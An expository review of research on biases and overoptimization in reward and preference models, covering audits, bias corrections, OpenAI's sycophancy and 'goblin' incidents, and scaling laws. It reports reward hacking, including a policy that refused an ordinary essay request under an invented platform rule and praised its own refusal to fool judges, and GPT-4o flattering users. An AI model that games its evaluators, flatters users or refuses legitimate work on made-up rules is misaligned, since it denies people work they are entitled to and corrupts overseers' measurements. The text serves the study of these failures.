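| Round | Property | Average change in score | How often Claude chose the answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

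The search turned to triple spaces because one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. People listing 19 features to check probably wouldn't have included triple spaces. The effect also appeared on new prompts about politics, though not for every topic.

Wang and colleagues searched 20 topics, found 17 candidates in seven of them, and confirmed ten on new prompts, using three different models to do the editing. One candidate, which involved made-up quotations from officials, led them to a broader fault. They tested invented details in general, in answers about events that never happened, and found that such details raised the score by 2.5 points on average.

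Some items on the list may not be faults. When users ask for support for a conspiracy theory, one confirmed "bias" is suggesting that they speak to a mental health professional if the topic distresses them. Many people would call that good advice. The search finds places where the preference model and Claude disagree, but a person still has to decide which is wrong.

To see what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted three known biases, such as one for answers that open with "Sure", and ran the step that proposes properties. That step worked best when the sampled answers included a fair share with the property and a fair share without it. It usually failed when almost none of them had the property. They conclude that the search has probably not missed any obvious and widespread bias in the Skywork model, but has probably missed others.

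### Why a clean audit is not a guarantee

Any audit that relies on random samples can miss rare faults. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains something that the preference model greatly overrates. An auditor who reads 300 random answers has a 74% chance of seeing no such answer. A developer who uses the preference model to select the best of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of generating at least one, and the model will then rank it first. Training a language model on the preference model's scores also favors such answers.

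Researchers can score every one-token answer to a prompt, but checking every longer answer is impossible. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows ten billion two-token answers. A guarantee about what the model rewards would require a proof about the network that covers all possible answers, and none of these methods is designed to produce one.

Repeating an audit during training, on the policy's latest answers, would make it more likely to catch the faults that the policy is starting to exploit. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn to exploit some of the faults they found, because it would hardly ever write the text that triggers them. For example, few language models put three spaces between words. Training can also lead a policy to write answers unlike any that the auditor sampled, and these may exploit faults that the audit missed.

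## Biases found in current preference models

Some of the faults that audits find in preference models were known years ago, when researchers complained that the models favour long, confident and flattering answers. Preference models have since become much better at benchmarks, so these faults should be fading if they came only from small networks and too little data.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open preference models. One dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, a small, older language model. The other four are recent, with one from the Allen Institute for AI and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the Llama-based model that led RewardBench 2. For most of the tests, they used questions with known answers, changed one property of an answer, such as its length, and checked whether the preference model still scored a correct answer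 above a wrong one.

### Long answers and hedged answers

For each of a set of school mathematics problems, a language model wrote a correct solution and a wrong one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then padded the correct solution, to an average of 477 words. The table gives the share of problems on which each preference model scored the correct solution above the wrong one:

| Preference model | Correct solution short | Correct solution padded |
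|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The old model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of equal length, so its 83.7% comes from favoring longer ones. The recent models are biased against length instead. Their developers chose training data that would discourage padding, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. A padded correct solution is still better than a wrong one, even if a reader may well dislike the padding. Part of the drop might be justified if the language model introduced mistakes while padding.

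The newer models penalise length only in some cases. On RewardBench 2, all four tend to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. This may just be because the better answers there are longer.

Hedging has a similar effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and left the wrong answer unhedged. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for the old model, which was already close to chance, and 22.6 to 30.6 points for the recent ones. When both answers are wrong, a preference model should score the hedged one higher. The top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 did so for 0.7% of the mathematics questions and for no more than 10% of the questions in any of the four datasets. A policy trained on its scores would be rewarded for stating guesses as facts.

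The order of options matters too. When a question listed the possible answers in a sentence, the accuracy of the top model on RewardBench 2 differed by 24 points on mathematics depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On one of the other datasets, the order did not affect the model's accuracy.

### Subtracting one direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove these biases without retraining. They averaged h, the list of numbers that reaches the scoring layer, over answers with a property, such as hedging, and over matching answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The correction is

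h_new = h − α · (p·h) · p.

The product p·h measures how strongly the property shows in an answer, and with α = 1 the correction removes all of it. With the usual scoring weights w, the score changes from w·h to

w·h − α · (p·h) · (w·p).

The correction therefore cancels what the scoring weights had added or deducted for that property. If hedging always moved h in the same direction, the hedged and direct versions of an answer would have equal scores after the correction.

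For hedging, this came close to happening. The average loss of accuracy shrank from 22.6 points to almost nothing, and no model lost more than 1.8 points. The remaining preference was useful because models now tended to score the direct version higher when they had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version higher when they had not. The models evidently contained some information about their own reliability, which a general preference for directness had obscured.

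In three of the four recent models, the length correction also recovered more than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to padding, which suggests that length rather than new mistakes caused most of the drop. In the RewardBench 2 leader, it recovered less than a third. Position bias decreased only in some cases. The leader's gap on mathematics narrowed from 24 points to 19.

Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Their practical benefit may also be small. When each preference model picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from the old model.

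Subtracting a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the preference model scored highest. Ideally, the model would favour high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the rest. Full subtraction raised the correlation between the preferred label and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the RewardBench 2 leader. Setting α to 0.5 left the leader's correlation at 0.35.

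### Why flattery and style resist

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right, by adding a line to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only questions the preference model got right without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The larger Qwen-based model did best and the old model did worst. The Allen Institute's recent model was nearly as bad as the old one, at 58%. The rubric ARGO produced for OpenAI's ordinary users also described a mild form of sycophancy.

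Subtracting a direction for agreement fails because the same direction also helps the model rank answers correctly when the user is right. Suppose that agreeing with the user adds 2 points to an answer's score. On one question, the model would otherwise put the right answer 1 point ahead, but the user suggests the wrong answer, which then wins by 1. On another question, the model would otherwise put the wrong answer 1 point ahead, but the user suggests the right answer, which then wins by 1. Removing the 2 points corrects the first result but makes the second one wrong.

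On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the correction cut the larger Qwen-based model's rate of giving in to wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its rate of accepting correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The Allen Institute's model lost most of its ability to benefit from correct suggestions and, on mathematics, gave in to wrong ones more often than before. A developer who wants a judge to ignore users' guesses might accept the Qwen-based model's trade-off, but is unlikely to accept the Allen Institute model's.

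Fein and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from h whether the user the model agreed with was right or wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.49 and 0.77. The same kind of classifier scored 0.84 to 1.00 at telling padded solutions from short ones. The preference models apparently represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so there is no direction to subtract that would remove only agreement with users who are wrong.

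Their evidence about style is harder to interpret. For 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, they measured how much more probability each of ten language models assigned to an answer than the other nine typically did. An answer that one model rates as unusually probable presumably sounds like that model. This measure's correlation with the preference models' scores averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.37 for one pairing of a language model with a preference model. All five preference models tended to give higher scores to answers that sounded like Qwen2.5-7B.

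Fein and colleagues regard this correlation as a style bias. They think it can't be removed with a single direction because style is mixed up with content and varies from prompt to prompt. However, the test doesn't hold quality fixed. Answers that sound like a fairly capable language model may also be better, so part of the correlation may reflect quality.

### Where the models and people disagree

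A preference for lists or technical words is a fault only if people don't share it, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of four models with those of people. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on an earlier Skywork collection. The comparison covered length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers in a pair were therefore rewrites that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair.

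The models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that reflects disagreement among people. If 75% of people prefer one answer, the majority of a panel of three will still choose the other 16% of the time. This could explain the models' disagreement with people on lists, which was only about 13% of pairs. The models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of pairs, which is worse than choosing at random.

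Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models'. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer used jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models turn slight imbalances like this into strong preferences.

The Bradley–Terry model can explain this simply. A 54.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18. In ordinary pairs, larger differences in accuracy or relevance outweigh a gap of that size. But when two answers differ only in jargon, the 0.18 gap puts the one with jargon ahead every time, so a 54% preference becomes a 100% one. Counting wins therefore exaggerates the strength of the model's preference for jargon. The bias still matters in training, because adding jargon raises a policy's reward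 whenever the gap is positive and nothing else about the answer changes.

To fix the data, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to show the feature strongly, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. The models' overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the extra training pushed them too far the other way. Average scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed both the biases and the effects of the extra training.

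General-purpose language models showed a stronger bias toward flattery in the same test. When used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

### When a correction moves the problem

Correcting a bias can also do damage that no test of the preference model reveals. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model on scores from the top-ranked preference model on RewardBench 2. To discourage long answers, they deducted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times.

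| | No deduction | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The deduction shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so those questions would not have revealed the damage. Without the deduction, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the deduction caused the change.

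Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimisation pressure moving from one bias to another. The preference model gives hedged answers lower scores, so a policy that has to save tokens can drop hedges to shorten its answers and raise its score. That fits the hedging results well, but shorter answers may also have left the policy less room to reason, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

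They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that only shifts it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In the proof, the preference model, the correction and the test answers stay the same, but changing the language model that training starts from can turn a success into a failure, because different starting models lead to different answers after training. A developer can check whether a correction removed the bias by training one policy with the correction and one without it, then comparing their true quality and their other suspect features. But this check covers only the features that somebody thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 30 published corrections, including the subtraction method, and found none that reported all this evidence.

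### Preferences that come from the language model

Each of these tests starts with a bias that the researchers already suspected. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* describes a search that doesn't require a suspected bias. Ten preference models scored every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same comparisons, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to forms of "freedom".

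The lowest scores look more like errors. Some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", scored near the bottom, among terms for violent crime or fragments of computer code. According to the paper, such words appear mostly in the harmful answers that annotators reject, so the models learn to give low scores to the words themselves. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After an adjustment for how positive or negative each word is, this held for five of the ten models on the "greatest thing" question and for eight when the question asked for the worst thing.

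Human comparisons are unlikely to settle whether love is greater than freedom, and on such questions a preference model's scores depend partly on the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 54 versions of the question and a word list from psychology that separates *agency* (success, freedom, ability) from *communion* (love, family, friendship). Across ten leading preference models, the Llama-based ones ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their top ten, averaging 3.7 to 2.3, compared with 5 to 0 for the Gemma-based models.

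The underlying language models differ in the same way, both before and after their developers tuned them to follow instructions. To compare two of them, Christian and colleagues scored each word by

½ (p + q) · log(q / p),

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the word as a reply and q the probability that Llama gives it. The logarithm is the same kind of ratio that DPO treats as a reward, and the factor in front keeps words that neither model would ever use from dominating the result. If Gemma replied "love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%, the word would score −0.44. "Freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

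That growth was between the underlying language models, not preference models. The preference models that Christian and colleagues trained had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether larger preference models inherit more.

Christian and colleagues trained pairs of preference models, one on Gemma and one on Llama, with identical data and settings. They used either 77,000 comparisons from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from a separate collection, and saved the models every 1,000 steps. In the Skywork run, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start and narrowed quickly, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Across the runs, the gap depended heavily on the number of comparisons and little on their source. It took about 100,000 comparisons to mostly close it.

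This partly supports the view that more data fixes such faults, since 100,000 comparisons is far fewer than the 26 million used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. The training method also updated only a small set of added weights, and full training might erase more of what the models inherited. But models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. A Gemma and a Llama model from another team also still differed greatly after more than 630,000, although that team used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text. Agency and communion are only two of the many values that a preference model could inherit, and others may take more data to remove.

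### Two incidents at OpenAI

Large developers have far more data than these experiments used, but rewards for unwanted responses have still affected their products. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

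OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't say how it trained the primary signal, so the incident is poor evidence against preference models trained on comparisons. Such a model may even have been limiting the sycophancy.

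But the case does show how easily testing can miss a bias. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI's measures in such trials include clicks and side-by-side preferences, so more comparisons from the same users might not have exposed the problem.

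In the other incident, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for sounding like "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared answers to the same task, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them.

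In its account, OpenAI does not say whether this reward was trained on comparisons. It could have been a preference model, or a language model grading answers against a description of the personality. The habit spread beyond the answers that the reward had scored. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks that later training on the model's own answers reinforced the habit.

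OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and has since removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to keep them out.

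## What happens when a model is trained harder against the score

A reward that overrates one word barely affects a single answer, but over many training steps such a reward gave ChatGPT a habit of mentioning goblins. Critics of the single score expect other errors to grow in the same way, and to do more harm as language models are trained harder against the score and become more capable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this the proxy compression hypothesis, because the score compresses many human values into one number. The survey argues for the hypothesis but doesn't measure it.

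Two predictions follow from the hypothesis, and experiments can test them separately. The first is that optimising harder against a fixed score eventually lowers true quality. The second is that true quality falls further when a more capable policy is optimised against the same score.

### How quality rises and then falls

Testing the first prediction requires judging the policy's answers repeatedly during training, which is expensive if the judges are people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a preference model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a smaller model's score, the proxy score, and used the gold score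 to track answer quality.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it doesn't have to be measured.

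The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. That is at d = α/2β, and the gain there is α²/4β. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, quality is highest when the model picks the top-scoring answer from 147. Picking from 60,000 gives about the same quality as picking from four, but requires generating 15,000 times as many answers. The coefficients are invented, but the shape of the curve is well tested. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to 60,000 and found that the formula still predicted the gold scores.

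Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain, so its curve peaks at a larger KL divergence. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead. DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate scoring network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO, with quality judged by GPT-4.

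Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Choosing high scores then partly means choosing lucky errors, and the share of each apparent improvement that is real is

Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) ).

If the variance of the error is one third that of the quality, three quarters of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. Harder selection would then always help, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in quality to answers unlike any in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

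### Larger preference models and larger policies

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and β shrank smoothly as they grew. In the example, a small drop in β from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the peak from 1.00 to 1.25 and moves it from 147 answers to about 1,400. Increasing the proxy's size therefore raises the peak and delays the fall that follows, but even the largest proxy's curve has a peak.

The second prediction did poorly in this experiment. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and had less to gain, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a preference model, and that the curves might no longer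 hold once models could.

Later evidence is mixed. NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra described larger policies exploiting the reward model more, especially when the reward model was small. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collected published trends and found conflicting results on reward hacking. In one of them, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained by direct methods overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy's ability, because in DPO the same network is both the policy and the implicit preference model, so a larger network also improves the scoring.

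### How far more comparisons help

More comparisons also raised the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min( log M, K ).

Their model reduces training to picking an answer from a list. Each answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and suits any given prompt with probability p. The starting policy picks answers without regard to quality. They ask how much a policy can improve on it by using the comparisons.

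The number of comparisons is one limit on how much the policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy can pick the highest of about 2pM draws from a bell curve. The highest of N draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and this bound grows very slowly with N.

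The KL divergence sets the other limit. A standard inequality restricts how much an average can change when a probability distribution moves by K. For qualities that follow a bell curve, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive number t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Since both limits hold, the smaller one decides:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] ).

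To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues use the M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of the suitable answers, small enough to keep the KL divergence within K, and picks the highest-ranked. For large M and K, this gets within a factor of about 1.41 of the limit, even if the comparisons are noisy.

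When data are the limit, adding comparisons improves the gain slowly. Squaring the number of comparisons doubles log M, which multiplies the gain by only 1.41. Doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, which means going from 600 comparisons to 130 billion, for example. If p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million adds about 17%. The law also suggests how hard to optimise, since K should rise in step with log M. The KL divergence of best-of-n rises with log n, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from roughly ten times as many answers.

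The theory predicts that answer quality levels off, rather than falls, as a model is trained harder against the score. It assumes an ideal preference model, which estimates each answer's quality as well as the comparisons allow, and choosing answers by those estimates never lowers their expected quality. The fall in quality in the experiments must come from differences between a trained network and that ideal.

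In their own experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter preference model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each proxy then chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and they recorded the highest gold score it reached for any number of answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M, where M is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in that score between training sets. Curves in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%, so the gains from more data shrank as the training set grew.

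The square root is less certain. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The difference matters because under log M, squaring the amount of data would double the gain. √log M fit better for the larger proxies, but the range from 600 to 300,000 is too narrow for the two curves to differ much.

Part of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts, because Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each. The smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The researchers also only chose among or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and did not train a policy.

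### Why the more accurate judge can be the worse teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not produce stronger language models, so the preference model with the highest held-out accuracy may not be the best one to train with. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested this with generative judges on short-story writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026).

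Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, in which the story with more votes counted as the preferred one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Its verdicts on other pairs served as training data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges named the better story immediately, while reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. Each judge was then used to train a policy of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and a DPO update trained the policy on that choice.

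On fixed pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. In training, they usually did worse. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies on the Elo scale from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry model with different units: a lead of 400 points means winning ten times out of eleven. The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was when an answer-only judge had trained it:

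| Policy size | Judge size | Lead under answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge did better in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. Five of the intervals are entirely above zero. But the intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the recorded comparisons, and each row is based on one training run per judge.

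A separate test had a similar result. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The policy trained with a version that was 79.2% accurate was better than the one trained with the final version, which was 82.3% accurate.

Accuracy can mislead in this way because it counts all errors equally. One judge might get 20 pairs in 100 wrong, with no pattern to its mistakes, while another gets only ten wrong, each time by favouring a story with a certain stock opening. The first judge's errors largely cancel out in training, but those of the second, more accurate judge all push the policy towards the stock opening. Held-out accuracy is also measured on old pairs of answers, and a policy in training soon writes new kinds. Raychev and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not measure whether it accounts for their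 results.

This study is the best support for the second prediction. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps, while the 4-billion policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion policy at around step 130. Faster learning alone would not explain the 8-billion policy's early peak, because under the answer-only judge it peaked at step 450, with the highest rating of any run. A more capable policy may therefore find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but how much harm that does depends on the judge.

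Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion answer-only judge with a 14-billion one raised the best rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

The comparison does not show that written reasoning is harmful. The two types of judge were also trained differently. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, and the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. The gold judge was itself an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have similar preferences to the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, it chose the answer-only side 42 times, barely more than half.

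### When the stand-in for people is fooled

All these experiments measure true quality with a model, which can itself be wrong. In an example from Gao and colleagues' appendix, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The gold model, which stood in for true quality, scored the usual answer, "A sponge", at 0.48 and an answer about potholes damaging vehicles at 0.55. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of occasional errors, but it doesn't remove the errors that the gold model makes consistently, which are the ones a policy can learn.

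Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw a policy do that in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They trained smaller judges on its grades from 0 to 9, then used those judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

When judges graded without reasoning, the results followed the familiar pattern, with the training judge's grades climbing towards the maximum while the gold judge's grades rose and then collapsed. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, the gold judge's grades kept rising, the reverse of what happened with stories, and rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

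Reading the answers explained the jump. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the best-scoring policy refused on the grounds that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its reply, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned this very request. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they read. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against it, but the strategy still worked. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the creative-writing part of that benchmark, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

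A small model can already carry out the active manipulation that Gao and colleagues expected from stronger future models. Anyone who looked only at the gold grades would have reported a success, and an experiment that stopped after 500 steps would not have revealed the strategy.

The two studies may contradict each other less than they seem to. Liu, Yu and colleagues' successful judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped that step and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, the gold grades collapsed with reasoning judges too. A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses as well, so a policy that learns to exploit them gets high grades from both. Agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers did little to predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter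 judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3.

The stories had a similar problem. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the best answer-only policy's stories began with the same line. The gold judge could not detect this repetition because it compared stories one pair at a time, but a person would notice it after reading ten stories.

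Tests with human ratings exist, but only for very light optimisation. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gradually shifted weight towards the items with higher proxy scores and tracked the average human rating. For small shifts they prove that

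gain ≈ A · √KL + B · KL.

This has the same form as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues found by trial, with B in place of −β. A depends on how strongly the proxy correlates with the ratings. B depends on whether the relationship persists among the items that the proxy rates very high or very low, so two proxies with equal correlations can have different curves. Estimates of A and B from 30% of the items predicted the human ratings of the rest better than A alone did.

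But the largest KL divergence that Choi and colleagues tested was 0.10, which is less than the 0.19 produced by choosing the better of two answers. Their results support the early rise with human data but don't test the fall. The evidence for the fall still comes mainly from models judging models. In the example above, the fall begins at a KL divergence forty times the largest one tested with human ratings.

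### What the remedies achieve

One remedy is to train several preference models and combine their scores, for instance by using the lowest, so that a bad answer gets a high score only if every model overrates it. According to experiments reviewed in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), these evaluator ensembles can substantially reduce overoptimisation, particularly when the comparisons contain many labelling errors. They work better if the models differ in pretraining and not just in the last stage of training. They do not eliminate the problem, because some errors are common to every model, as Eisenstein and colleagues also found. For the same reason, disagreement among the models is not a reliable sign of error. The review cites a 2022 experiment in which disagreement was only weakly related to the actual errors.

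Limiting the KL divergence helps less than its wide use suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve rather than improving the curve, although they caution that this result may depend on their settings. A penalty also failed to prevent the collapse in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments. In the story-writing study, the weakest of five penalties gave the best policy, with a peak rating of 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest. Those runs had evidently not reached the point where stopping early helps. A limit is useful if the developer knows where quality peaks, which requires a measure of quality other than the proxy score.

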